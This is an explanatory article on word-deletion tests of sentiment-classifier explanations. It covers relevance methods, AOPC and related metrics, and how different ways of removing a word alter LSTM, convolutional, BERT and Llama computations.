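# Word-deletion tests of sentiment explanations: why removing the top-ranked words can mislead about what a model uses

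## What is a word-deletion test meant to show?

A word-deletion test checks an explanation that ranks the words of a sentence by how much they mattered to a text classifier's output. The tester removes the top-ranked words, runs the classifier again and records how much its output changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour. Researchers mostly use the results to compare explanation methods. Sentiment classifiers, which sort text by the opinion it expresses, have been a common test bed since the mid-2010s.

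### From words to relevance scores

A typical sentiment classifier takes a sentence from a film review and returns one number for each class, with classes ranging, for example, from "very negative" to "very positive". A final step turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one, and each probability serves as the model's confidence in that class. The classifier is a neural network, which works only on numbers, so it represents each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The list is the same length for every word, and its individual numbers need not mean anything to a person. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) explains the predictions of a network whose embeddings each contain 60 numbers.

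The network combines these embeddings through many steps of arithmetic, so the output alone doesn't show which words most influenced it. An explanation method therefore gives each word a relevance score, a number that represents how strongly the word counts for or against a chosen class, called the target class. The target can be the class the model predicted or the true class, which is the label a human annotator gave. When the model misclassifies a sentence, these two classes differ, so the scores depend on which one is the target.

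*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score for the target class and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it fed forward, and the total stays constant. A word's relevance score is the sum of the shares that reach its embedding, and it is positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it.

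Sensitivity analysis instead uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output score changes when each number in a word's embedding changes slightly. It squares these rates and adds them up for each word. Squaring removes the sign, so the score shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not the direction of the change. Arras and colleagues give the example of a review complaining that a film is "neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". With "very negative" as the target class, sensitivity analysis gives "thrilling" a comparatively high score, while LRP gives it a negative one.

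Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, needs no access to the network's internals. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time and measured each word's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of its probability). Some words had negative importance. For example, one of their networks did better on a lukewarm review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance" when "revelatory" was removed.

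### Faithful or merely convincing

These methods often disagree about the same sentence, and the highlighted words alone don't show which method is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often treated as one: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model arrived at its output.

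Suppose a classifier has learned from its training reviews that a certain director's name nearly always appears with praise. It labels "Another wonderful film from [director]" as positive, and an explanation highlights "wonderful". Most readers would find that explanation plausible. But if the classifier relied on the name, the explanation is unfaithful, and it hides a fault that a developer would want to find.

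Human judgement cannot close this gap. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers also have no answer key, because they can inspect every number inside the network but none is labelled as a reason. They use proxies instead, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such methods, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

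The definition of faithfulness also varies. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) refers to the model's behaviour for a particular input. The second wording fits deletion tests better, since they compare only a model's outputs.

### The premise, and its origin in images

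A word-deletion test assumes that if a word mattered to the model's output, removing it should change the output more than removing a random word would. Arras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole explanation methods. If words are deleted in the order of each method's scores, the method that best identifies the important words should hurt the model's performance most. Random deletion serves as a baseline because removing almost any word may lower the model's confidence, so a drop means little until one knows how large a drop random deletions produce.

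The design came from image recognition, where it is called pixel-flipping. In the 2015 work on LRP, pixels could take only two values, and the test switched them from one to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015; journal version 2017). They ranked small square regions of each image by relevance, overwrote them with random values, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. They did this for the first 100 regions, about 16 per cent of the image, on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and used random orderings as a baseline. LRP produced the steepest falls in score on all three collections, and sensitivity analysis did worse than random ordering on one of them.

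Samek and colleagues chose random values deliberately. They wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowered the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. A later review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), instead filled the holes by inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings, to avoid visual artefacts. So even within image work, the replacement for a removed pixel changed while the premise stayed the same. Text raises the same problem, since a tester can delete a word outright or replace it with a vector of zeros, a special token or another word.

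### Measuring the fall

The deletion curve plots $p_c(x^{(k)})$, the model's confidence in the target class $c$, against $k$. Here $x^{(k)}$ is the sentence $x$ without its $k$ top-ranked words. With many sentences, a tester can average the confidence or plot the share of sentences that the model still classifies correctly, as Arras and colleagues did. A ranking that puts the important words first should make the curve drop early.

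To compare curves, researchers condense each into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is the average fall over the $K$ deletion steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p_c(x)-p_c(x^{(k)})\right]$$

For a whole test set one averages this over the sentences as well.

Suppose a model labels a fairly long sentence as positive with 0.90 confidence. Two explanation methods rank the sentence's words differently. For each ranking, a tester deletes the top three words in order.

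| Words deleted | Confidence, ranking A | Fall, A | Confidence, ranking B | Fall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average fall | | **0.45** | | **0.30** |

Ranking A scores higher, 0.45 to 0.30. Nearly all of its lead comes from the first two deletions. The curves have almost met after three, and they would end at the same point if the tester deleted every word, because both sentences would then be empty. A ranking therefore gets a higher AOPC mainly by putting the top words in the right order, and the size of the gap between two rankings depends on where the tester stops. AOPC uses the relevance scores only to order the words, so a method that gave the top three words scores of 10, 2 and 1 would do exactly as well as one that gave the same words 3, 2 and 1.

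Conventions vary slightly. Samek and colleagues count the unmodified input as a step and divide by $K+1$, which would change the two results to 0.3375 and 0.225. A still does better by the same ratio, but figures from papers that use different conventions can't be compared directly.

Two related measures work on a set of words instead of a full ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined them for a rationale $R$, the set of words that an explanation singles out, with the predicted class as the target:

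$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p_c(x)-p_c(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed from the sentence. Higher is better, and a negative value means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly drove its decision. Sufficiency is how much confidence falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. In the invented example, taking the top three words as the rationale gives ranking A a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and ranking B a comprehensiveness of 0.50. If the model still returned a confidence of 0.80 when given only A's three words, A's sufficiency would be 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

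A single cut-off makes A and B look much closer than the full curve did, and a cut-off at one word would have made them look further apart (0.30 against 0.05). To make the result depend less on the choice of cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also average over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words, and call this average AOPC too.

DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews, from a 2019 classifier built on the language model BERT, show why such measures are useful. People had marked the passages that supported each label, so an explanation could be scored both for agreement with those marks and for comprehensiveness. Attention weights, the numbers by which the network weights its internal representations of the words, agreed best with the human marks, scoring 0.417 compared with 0.259 for random scores. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's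 outputs on altered copies of the text, scored 0.280. LIME did better than attention on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 compared with 0.129, while random scores reached 0.058. DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention can give plausible explanations that are not faithful.

That reading is reasonable, but it assumes that comprehensiveness measures faithfulness, and DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. LIME may also have had an advantage, since it computes its scores by altering the text and measuring how the output changes, which is close to what the test does. Leave-one-out is even closer to the test. If both remove words in the same way and measure the same output, the word that leave-one-out ranks first is by construction the one whose removal causes the largest fall, so no other ranking can beat it at the first step.

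Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree, ranking the same two explanations of the same output in opposite order. For example, a strongly positive word may score well on sufficiency because the model stays confident when given only that word, but poorly on comprehensiveness because the model stays just as confident when the word is removed. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the explanation. Highlighting a set of words can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and readers can't tell from the highlighting which is meant.

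### What the subtraction takes for granted

All these formulas subtract one output from another and attribute the whole difference to the removed words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write both comprehensiveness and sufficiency with an explicit replacement function, the rule for what stands in a removed word's place. This makes clear that a word is important only by comparison with another input, which the tester has made up. Explanation methods also have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this among the five choices around which they organise their survey, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

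According to Jacovi and Goldberg, erasure tests also rest on the assumption that each part of an input contributes independently of the others. They report that researchers in the field commonly make this assumption, but they do not endorse it. It looks doubtful for sentiment, because "not" can reverse the effect of "good".

The test also assumes more than its premise supports. The premise is that removing a word that mattered will change the output. The tester relies on the converse, that if removing a word changes the output, the word mattered. This holds only if nothing else about the removal could have changed the output. Ranking A scored 0.30 for its first deletion, but that number measures the word's contribution only if the deletion removed the word's evidence and did nothing else.

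## How did the first sentiment experiments delete words, and what did they find?

Early explanations of sentiment networks were not tested by deleting words. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) presented heatmaps of how strongly the training error responded to small changes in each number of a word's embedding, and readers had to judge them by eye. For "I hate the movie", all three networks in the paper responded most to "hate". This makes the heatmaps plausible, but doesn't show that they reflect what the networks used. Arras and colleagues later ran their deletion tests on one of the networks from this work.

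### Erasing words as an explanation

Li and colleagues ran their 2016 erasure experiments on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, with every sentence and every phrase within it labelled on a five-step scale. They trained three networks. The simplest was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary. The second was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which adds gates, multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each new word enters the summary and how much of the old summary stays. The third was a bidirectional LSTM, or bi-LSTM, which runs one LSTM forwards through the sentence and another backwards, then uses both final summaries to classify it. The three networks classified 45.3, 50.1 and 52.6 per cent of the sentences correctly, in that order.

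With $S$ for the model's loss on the correct label, their importance score for a word can be written as

$$I=\frac{S_{\text{erased}}-S}{S},\qquad S=-\log p(\text{correct label})$$

(The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but that would rule out the scores above 1 that the paper reports.) Li and colleagues averaged each word's score over the test sentences that contained it. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the bi-LSTM, 32 in the one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain recurrent network. Li and colleagues suggested that gates help a network focus on words that carry sentiment.

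Dividing by $S$ inflates the scores of models that were already confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the word's score is about 9.5. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30, a much larger drop, the score is only about 1.4. Part of the gap between the networks could therefore come from differences in their initial confidence.

Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the predicted label. Trying every combination takes too long, so they trained a second network to choose the deletions and rewarded it for flipping the label with few deletions. In hotel reviews, it often picked out phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service. They acknowledged that the technique is closely related to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a network to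 make mistakes. A deletion that flips a label may therefore reveal a weakness in the network rather than the reasons for its prediction.

All this work used erasure as the explanation, so there was no independent ranking to check. Li and colleagues said little about how they carried out the erasure. They set an erased embedding dimension to zero and then applied the same formula to whole words.

### Newsgroup posts and the zero vector

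In the same year, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used deletion on a different task to test which of two other explanation methods, LRP or sensitivity analysis, ranked words better. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, they trained a convolutional network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, which it did with 80.19 per cent accuracy. Such a network slides small filters along the text (here two words wide) and keeps each filter's strongest response. Three of the five authors had helped to introduce LRP the year before.

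They deleted a word by setting its vector to zero, which kept its position in the sequence and left the text the same length. They did this on the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words and tracked the classifier's accuracy. On posts that the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when they deleted the words that LRP ranked highest. It fell more slowly with sensitivity analysis's top-ranked words, but still clearly faster than with random deletion.

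*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), a longer study by the same five researchers, deleted up to 50 words per post and compared networks with filters one, two and three words wide. In this set-up, the zero vector already represented any word missing from the pre-trained embeddings. Zeroing a word therefore made it look much like an unknown word, and unknown words had probably appeared in training. This gave zeroing a justification that it doesn't automatically have in other models.

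Accuracy also fell more steeply in the networks with wider filters. Arras and colleagues suggested that deleting a word made it harder for those networks to extract the meaning of neighbouring words. If they were right, accuracy fell partly because the word was gone and partly because its removal disturbed the words around it.

### The 2017 sentiment test

In 2017 Arras and colleagues applied the design to sentiment, using an already trained bi-LSTM from the 2015 heatmap work and the treebank's 2,210 test sentences. The model put 46.3 per cent of the sentences in the right one of five classes. With neutral sentences left out, it separated positive from negative with 82.9 per cent accuracy. The five-class task is harder because calling a "very positive" sentence "positive" counts as an error. But the model was weak even for its time, since Li and colleagues' bi-LSTM reached 52.6 per cent on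 the five-class task.

They kept the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. For each one, they computed relevance scores on the whole sentence, with the true class as the target. They then set the embeddings of up to five words to zero, in the order of those scores, and had the model classify the sentence again. In a ten-word sentence, five deletions remove half the words. They did not recompute the scores after each deletion, so the fifth word's rank still reflected its role in the full sentence.

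These experiments plotted accuracy, so a deletion that lowered the model's confidence in the right class from 0.90 to 0.50 would not change the curve as long as that class still ranked first. AOPC computed from confidence would include the full 0.40 drop.

Arras and colleagues split the sentences into two groups and deleted words in opposite orders of relevance. The model had classified every sentence in the first group correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. If the ranking is good, deleting the most relevant words first should remove the support for the correct answer and make accuracy drop quickly.

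In the second group the model was wrong, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Arras and colleagues therefore deleted words in increasing order of relevance, starting with those that counted most against the true class. If the ranking is good, accuracy should rise as these words are removed. One of their examples is the sentence "these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future". Its true class is "very negative", but the model classified it as "positive". With "very negative" as the target, LRP gave "remember" and "future" negative scores, so both would be deleted early.

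The second group was probably larger. If the model did about as well on the longer sentences as on the full test set, it got roughly 860 of the 1,849 right and 990 wrong.

LRP had the strongest effect in both directions. The results appeared as curves without a table of values, so the exact size of its lead is hard to determine. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences, as it had on the newsgroup posts.

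This second result could have been predicted without running the test. Sensitivity scores have no sign, so they can't identify words that oppose a class. The lowest possible score is zero, and it goes to words for which small changes barely affect the output. When Arras and colleagues listed the words with the lowest sensitivity scores for the class "very positive", they got "into", "what", "that", "a" and "of". Deleting such words leaves a wrong prediction unchanged, while random deletion will at least sometimes remove a word that was causing the mistake.

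The longer newsgroup study has a fairer comparison on misclassified texts, one that does not depend on the sign. Arras and colleagues computed relevance for the wrong class that the network had chosen, deleted the words with the highest scores and counted how many posts the network then classified correctly. This test was fair to sensitivity analysis because the method only had to identify words that mattered, yet deleting the words ranked highest by LRP still corrected more posts. That is better evidence for LRP than the reversed order provides, although it concerns topics and not sentiment.

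### True class or predicted class?

When a sentence is misclassified, the meaning of the relevance scores depends on the target class. Scores for the predicted class concern why the model gave its answer, while scores for the true class concern which words supported or blocked the correct answer. A developer looking for the cause of errors may want the true-class scores, but computing them requires the correct label, which a user of a deployed classifier doesn't have.

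The group later recommended using the predicted class as the target when explaining single sentences. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) found LRP's explanations more helpful with this target and noted that the predicted class is the one the model is most confident about. But their deletion test still used the true class, so for misclassified sentences it tests a different explanation from the one they recommend.

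### The 2019 comparison and its ceiling

The 2019 paper used the same bi-LSTM and the same 1,849 sentences, removed one, two or three words from each, and compared many more methods. The method it calls "gradient" is sensitivity analysis. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the corresponding number in the word's embedding and adds the products, which gives a signed score. Contextual decomposition separates the contribution of a chosen word from that of the rest of the sentence at each step of the LSTM's calculation.

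There were also four versions of LRP, which differ in how they divide relevance between an LSTM gate and the signal it multiplies. LRP-all, the rule from the 2017 paper, gives all the relevance to the signal. LRP-half splits it equally, LRP-prop divides it in proportion to the two values, and LRP-abs does the same with their absolute values.

Leave-one-out came in two forms as well. One records the change in the class's raw score, the other the change in its probability. Arras and colleagues used the probability version to set the top of their scale. With $\Delta$ for the average change in accuracy that a ranking produces, a method's result amounts to

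$$100\times\frac{\Delta_{\text{method}}-\Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{leave-one-out}}-\Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Random removal therefore scores 0 and leave-one-out scores 100.

| Method | Decreasing order, correctly classified sentences | Increasing order, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
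| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Leave-one-out, raw score | 96 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out, probability | 100 | 100 |

The standard deviations ran up to 16 points in the first column and 5 in the second, so the four methods between 92 and 100 are effectively tied, and Arras and colleagues treat them that way. The differences among the LRP rules are far too large to count as ties. Depending on how the rule handles gates, LRP's ranking performs either as well as leave-one-out or no better than chance, so a result for "LRP" on an LSTM means little without the name of the rule.

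The scale doesn't show how far accuracy fell in absolute terms. If random removal lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, leave-one-out by 50 and some method by 36, the method scores 65. It would also score 65 if the three falls were 4, 12 and 9.2 points, although far fewer predictions would have changed.

Arras and colleagues chose leave-one-out as the ceiling because it works in nearly the same way as the test, which makes it a sensible reference for how much damage removing a ranking's top words can do. It isn't a strict maximum, since leave-one-out considers words one at a time while the test removes up to three together. It also isn't a reference for what the model actually uses. LRP-all's score of 97 means that removing its top words does almost as much damage as removing the words leave-one-out ranks highest, and leave-one-out ranks words by the damage their removal does. In the same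 paper, leave-one-out was unreliable on a toy subtraction task where the correct relevance was known.

The other methods also differ in how close they are to the test. Take a purely linear classifier with the score

$$f(x)=\sum_t w_t\cdot x_t+b$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of word $t$ and $w_t$ the weights applied to it. Setting $x_t$ to zero lowers the score by exactly $w_t\cdot x_t$. Gradient times input gives the word that same number, and so does LRP if it passes no relevance on from the constant $b$. The squared gradient gives $\lVert w_t\rVert^2$, which doesn't depend on the word's embedding at all. So the plain gradient is at a disadvantage in this test from the start, because it describes tiny changes to an embedding and the test makes a large one.

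These equalities do not hold in a real LSTM. Gradient times input, a linear estimate of the effect of zeroing a word, reached only 66. The most substantial finding in the table is that LRP-all and contextual decomposition matched leave-one-out, even though neither is computed by deleting words. This is useful in practice because leave-one-out needs a separate run of the network for every word, while LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

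In the second column, even LRP-all achieves only about half of the ceiling's effect. Arras and colleagues attribute the similar shortfall of the raw-score version of leave-one-out to its ignoring the other classes' scores. In an invented example with two classes, the true class has a raw score of 1 and the wrong class a score of 3, so the model gives the true class a probability of 0.12. One word contributes 2.5 to the wrong class and nothing to the true one. Removing it lowers the wrong class's score to 0.5 and raises the true class's probability to 0.62, so the model now picks the true class. The raw-score version gives this word a relevance of zero because the true class's score hasn't changed, while the probability version ranks it among the first words to delete. LRP also starts from the raw score of a single class, so it is likely to miss the same words. LRP-all's result of 49 is probably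 due more to its explaining a raw score than to errors in explaining that score.

### Cutting words out instead

For the 2019 table, Arras and colleagues cut each word out of the sentence and joined up what was left, rather than setting the word's embedding to zero. They mention in a footnote that zeroing gave similar results. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a 2019 book chapter by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, repeats the test with up to five words. It explains that cutting words out produces more natural text, though the syntax of the shortened sentences may still be partly broken.

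The footnote suggests that the ranking of methods didn't depend on a peculiarity of the zero vector. But neither paper reports the figures for zeroing, and two crude replacements can agree even if both distort the results. The check also covers only one model and a few deletions per sentence, and in later experiments, using other replacements changed which explanation performed best.

These experiments can support a comparison between rankings on one model. On this bi-LSTM, removing the words that LRP-all ranks highest changes more predictions, averaged over these sentences, than removing those the gradient ranks highest. The average doesn't show that the explanation of any particular sentence is correct, and the result may not hold for other classifiers. Arras and colleagues declined to compare the deletion curves of their convolutional network with those of a simpler classifier based on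 word counts, because removing a word from a count has a different effect from setting its vector to zero.

The 2017 paper went further and concluded that LRP's scores reliably reveal the words that support or oppose a decision. Its random baseline is too weak to support that conclusion. Random deletion measures the harm from removing an average word, and it removes many words like "of" and "that", while few top-ranked words are of this kind. Zeroing a word such as "horrible" may also disturb the network more than zeroing "of" does, for reasons unrelated to sentiment. If so, the extra harm counts in favour of every ranking that puts "horrible" first.

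## What does a network compute when a word is zeroed, masked or cut out?

When a tester zeroes, masks or cuts out a word, an LSTM or a convolutional network runs its usual computation on the replacement or the shortened sentence, because it has no input that means "no word here". How much removing a word like "horrible" changes that computation depends on the replacement and on how the network is built.

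### Six ways to remove a word

Recent classifiers split text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and look up an embedding for each one. Their vocabularies also include special tokens for technical purposes, and testers have used three of these, MASK, UNK and PAD, to replace words.

| Replacement function | What stands in the word's place | Positions of later words |
|---|---|---|
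| Zero vector | An embedding made up of zeros | Unchanged |
| Slicing out | Nothing; the remaining words close up | Move forward |
| Mask token (MASK) | A learned embedding that marks a hidden word | Unchanged |
| Unknown token (UNK) | A learned embedding for text outside the vocabulary | Unchanged |
| Padding token (PAD) | The embedding of the filler that makes short texts as long as others in a batch | Unchanged |
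| Attention mask of 0 | The word itself, but other positions can't draw on it | Unchanged |

The last option exists only in networks that use attention. A further approach, input marginalisation, tries likely substitute words and averages the predictions.

If a tokeniser splits a word into three tokens, the tester also has to choose whether to replace it with one mask token or three. Using three keeps information about the word's length in the input.

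Researchers disagree about what the mask token does. BERT learned to use it in pre-training, when it predicted hidden words from their context. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left it out of their comparison because it never appears in the training of a sentiment classifier built on BERT. They expected unfamiliar inputs to lower the model's confidence, which would make the removed word look too important. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, also rejected the token, but they expected it to make importance scores too low, because BERT has learned to fill a masked position with a fitting word.

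Hase and colleagues found in 2021 that the mask token was one of the two replacements that reduced ordinary classifiers' accuracy the least. This is evidence against the mask token being especially disruptive, but BERT may still be predicting the missing words from context, which would also keep accuracy high.

### A zero vector in an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a memory cell, a list of numbers that it updates at every word. In the bi-LSTM that Arras and colleagues tested in 2017, the LSTM for each direction computes

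$$f_t=\sigma(W_f h_{t-1}+U_f x_t+b_f)$$

$$i_t=\sigma(W_i h_{t-1}+U_i x_t+b_i)$$

$$g_t=\tanh(W_g h_{t-1}+U_g x_t+b_g)$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current word and $h_{t-1}$ is the network's summary after the previous word. The weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$ are learned. The function $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ produces numbers between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell $c_{t-1}$ remains, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $g_t$ enters the new cell. An output gate $o_t$, with the same form as the other two gates, then produces the new summary, $h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$.

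Setting $x_t=0$ removes the three terms that contain $U$ and leaves everything else:

$$c_t=\sigma(W_f h_{t-1}+b_f)\odot c_{t-1}+\sigma(W_i h_{t-1}+b_i)\odot\tanh(W_g h_{t-1}+b_g)$$

So the gates still depend on the previous summary and the biases. The cell would stay unchanged only if the forget gate were exactly 1 and the candidate added nothing, or if the loss and the addition happened to cancel. The forget gate is computed with $\sigma$, which gets close to 1 but never reaches it.

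Suppose one entry of the cell holds 1.00 and that, at a zeroed word, the forget gate is 0.8, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate 0.1. The new value is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85. With the same gate and candidate values, a second zeroed word brings the entry to 0.73 and a third to 0.63. More zeroed words would move it towards 0.25, whatever its starting value. In a real LSTM the gate values would also change, because they depend on a summary that changes at each step. If the tester cuts the three words out instead, the LSTM takes no steps for them and the entry stays at 1.00.

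Whether a word is zeroed or sliced out affects how much importance the test gives it. If the original word would have raised the cell from 1.00 to 1.40, it added 0.55 compared with a zeroed word and 0.40 compared with a sliced-out one. The extra 0.15 comes from the update the LSTM makes when it receives zeros, not from the word.

The difference also spreads to later words, since the new summary feeds into every gate at the next step. In a bi-LSTM, the forward LSTM carries it to the words on the right and the backward LSTM carries it to the words on the left.

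The equations also show why zeroing "horrible" and zeroing "of" may change the network's computation by different amounts. Zeroing $x_t$ shifts the input to each gate by $-U x_t$. If two embeddings point in the same direction and one is twice as long, zeroing the longer one shifts the gates' inputs twice as far. Part of a word's measured effect may therefore reflect the length of its embedding.

LRP does not count the default update as any word's contribution. In the standard version used by Arras and colleagues, the biases absorb some of the relevance, and that share is not assigned to any word. A zeroed word would therefore get a relevance score close to zero, even though the LSTM still changes its memory at that position.

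### A zero vector in a convolutional network

A convolutional network has no running memory, so a zeroed word disturbs only the windows that contain it. For a filter two words wide, with weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ and a bias $b$, a common form of the response at position $j$ is

$$r_j=\max(0,\;u_1\cdot x_j+u_2\cdot x_{j+1}+b)$$

If both words in the window are zero, the filter returns $\max(0,b)$, a constant. If only the first is zero, the filter applies half of its pattern to the remaining word and returns $\max(0,\,u_2\cdot x_{j+1}+b)$.

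An invented filter responds to praise in two-word windows. It adds 2.0 for "good" in second place, −1.8 for "not" in first place and −0.3 for "is" in first place, with a bias of −0.1. In "is not good", the window "not good" gives 0.1. Zeroing "not" raises this to 1.9, while cutting it out creates the window "is good", which gives 1.6. Both edits remove the negation, but cutting also adds the filter's −0.3 for "is".

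The network keeps only each filter's strongest response. Zeroing a word therefore leaves a filter's output unchanged if the strongest response comes from a window that doesn't contain the word and none of the altered windows exceeds it. Zeroing a word alters more windows when the filter is wider, because a word in the middle of a text belongs to two windows of a two-word filter and three windows of a three-word filter. This fits the steeper falls that the longer newsgroup study found for wider filters.

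Zeroing every word also affects the two architectures differently. Each convolutional filter returns the same value regardless of the text's length, provided that the text fills at least one window. An LSTM's final state generally depends on how many zero vectors it has processed. Both networks still return a prediction, which usually isn't split evenly between the classes.

### A zero vector in BERT

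BERT is a transformer, a network that processes all tokens in parallel. Before the first layer, it adds three vectors for each token: the word embedding, a position embedding for the token's place in the sequence, and a segment embedding that shows which of two input texts the token belongs to. Setting the word embedding to zero leaves the position and segment embeddings in place.

BERT next applies layer normalisation to the sum $v$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this is

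$$\mathrm{LN}(v)=\gamma\odot\frac{v-\mathrm{mean}(v)}{\mathrm{sd}(v)}+\beta$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the numbers in $v$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Dividing by the standard deviation brings every vector to a similar scale. If the full sum had a standard deviation of 1.0 and the position and segment parts alone have one of 0.2, normalisation now magnifies those parts five times as much as before. The zeroed token enters the first layer at about normal strength, as a vector that marks a place and contains no word. In ordinary training BERT never receives such a vector, because every position holds some token.

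Other positions then draw on it through attention. For each position, a transformer multiplies the current vector by learned weights to produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value. The score between two positions comes from one's query and the other's key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

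Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The position then receives the sum of all the values, each weighted by its share $a_i$. A zeroed token in BERT has a key and a value like any other token, so it also gets a share, and its weighted value is included in the sum.

The phrase "set the embedding to zero" is ambiguous about where the zeroing happens. Zeroing the vector after layer normalisation would remove the position and segment embeddings along with the word embedding. But BERT adds biases when it computes keys and values, so even then the zeroed token would still have a key and a value, equal to those biases.

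In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) found that zeroed tokens still affected the output of a transformer that sorts DNA sequences into groups of organisms. They multiplied each token's embedding by a number between 0 and 1, and expected a fully zeroed sequence to give every group about the same probability. It didn't, because the classifier averaged the final vectors of all positions, including the zeroed ones. They had to apply the same multiplication again just before the averaging. Classifiers that use only the final vector of BERT's special classification token did not need this second step.

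To check the effect of the blanks, they also cut sequences into separate pieces and classified each piece by itself. Averaged over the broadest groups, the classifier's accuracy was 76.42 per cent when they zeroed the stretches marked as irrelevant, and 69.98 per cent on the separate relevant pieces. They concluded that the blanks had little influence. The comparison is loose, though, because the separate pieces also lost their connection to one another.

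### A zero vector in Llama

Meta's Llama language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. They generate text one token at a time and can classify a review by producing the word "Positive" or "Negative". In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) zeroed randomly chosen embeddings in Llama and in Mistral, a similar model, to test explanations of such outputs.

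In Llama's first layer, a word whose embedding is set to zero has a query, a key and a value of zero. Llama adds no position embedding to the word embedding, its normalisation leaves a zero vector unchanged, and it computes queries, keys and values without biases. It encodes position by rotating the queries and keys, and a rotated zero vector is still zero.

Every later position then gives the zeroed word a score of exactly 0. But 0 is an ordinary score, and softmax converts it into a positive share:

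$$a_{\text{zeroed}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j}e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the other available positions. The size of the share depends on their scores, as two invented cases show.

| Scores of the three words kept | Share of the zeroed word | Share of the top word kept, after zeroing | Share of the top word kept, with an attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 8% | 61% | 67% |
| −1, −2, −3 | 64% | 24% | 67% |

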